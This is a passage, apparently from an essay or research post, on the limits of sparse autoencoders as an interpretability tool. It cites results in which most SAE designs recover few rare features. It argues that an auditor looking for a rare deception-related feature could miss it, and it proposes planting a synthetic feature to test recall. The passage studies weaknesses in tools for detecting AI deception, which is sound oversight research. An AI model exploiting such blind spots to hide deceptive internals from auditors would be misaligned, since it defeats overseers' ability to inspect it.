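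Neither check helps much with something the method always misses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some common and many rare. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common.

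This weakens the advice to train several SAEs with new seeds. An auditor who looks for a rare feature related to deception might not find it in any of them, because they all favour common features. An untrained network would not expose the problem either. The auditor could instead plant a rare feature in the activations and see whether the SAEs find it, just as physiologists could check that the second heart was able to respond by putting acetylcholine directly on it. If the SAEs miss the planted feature, she can conclude very little from their failure to find one for deception.
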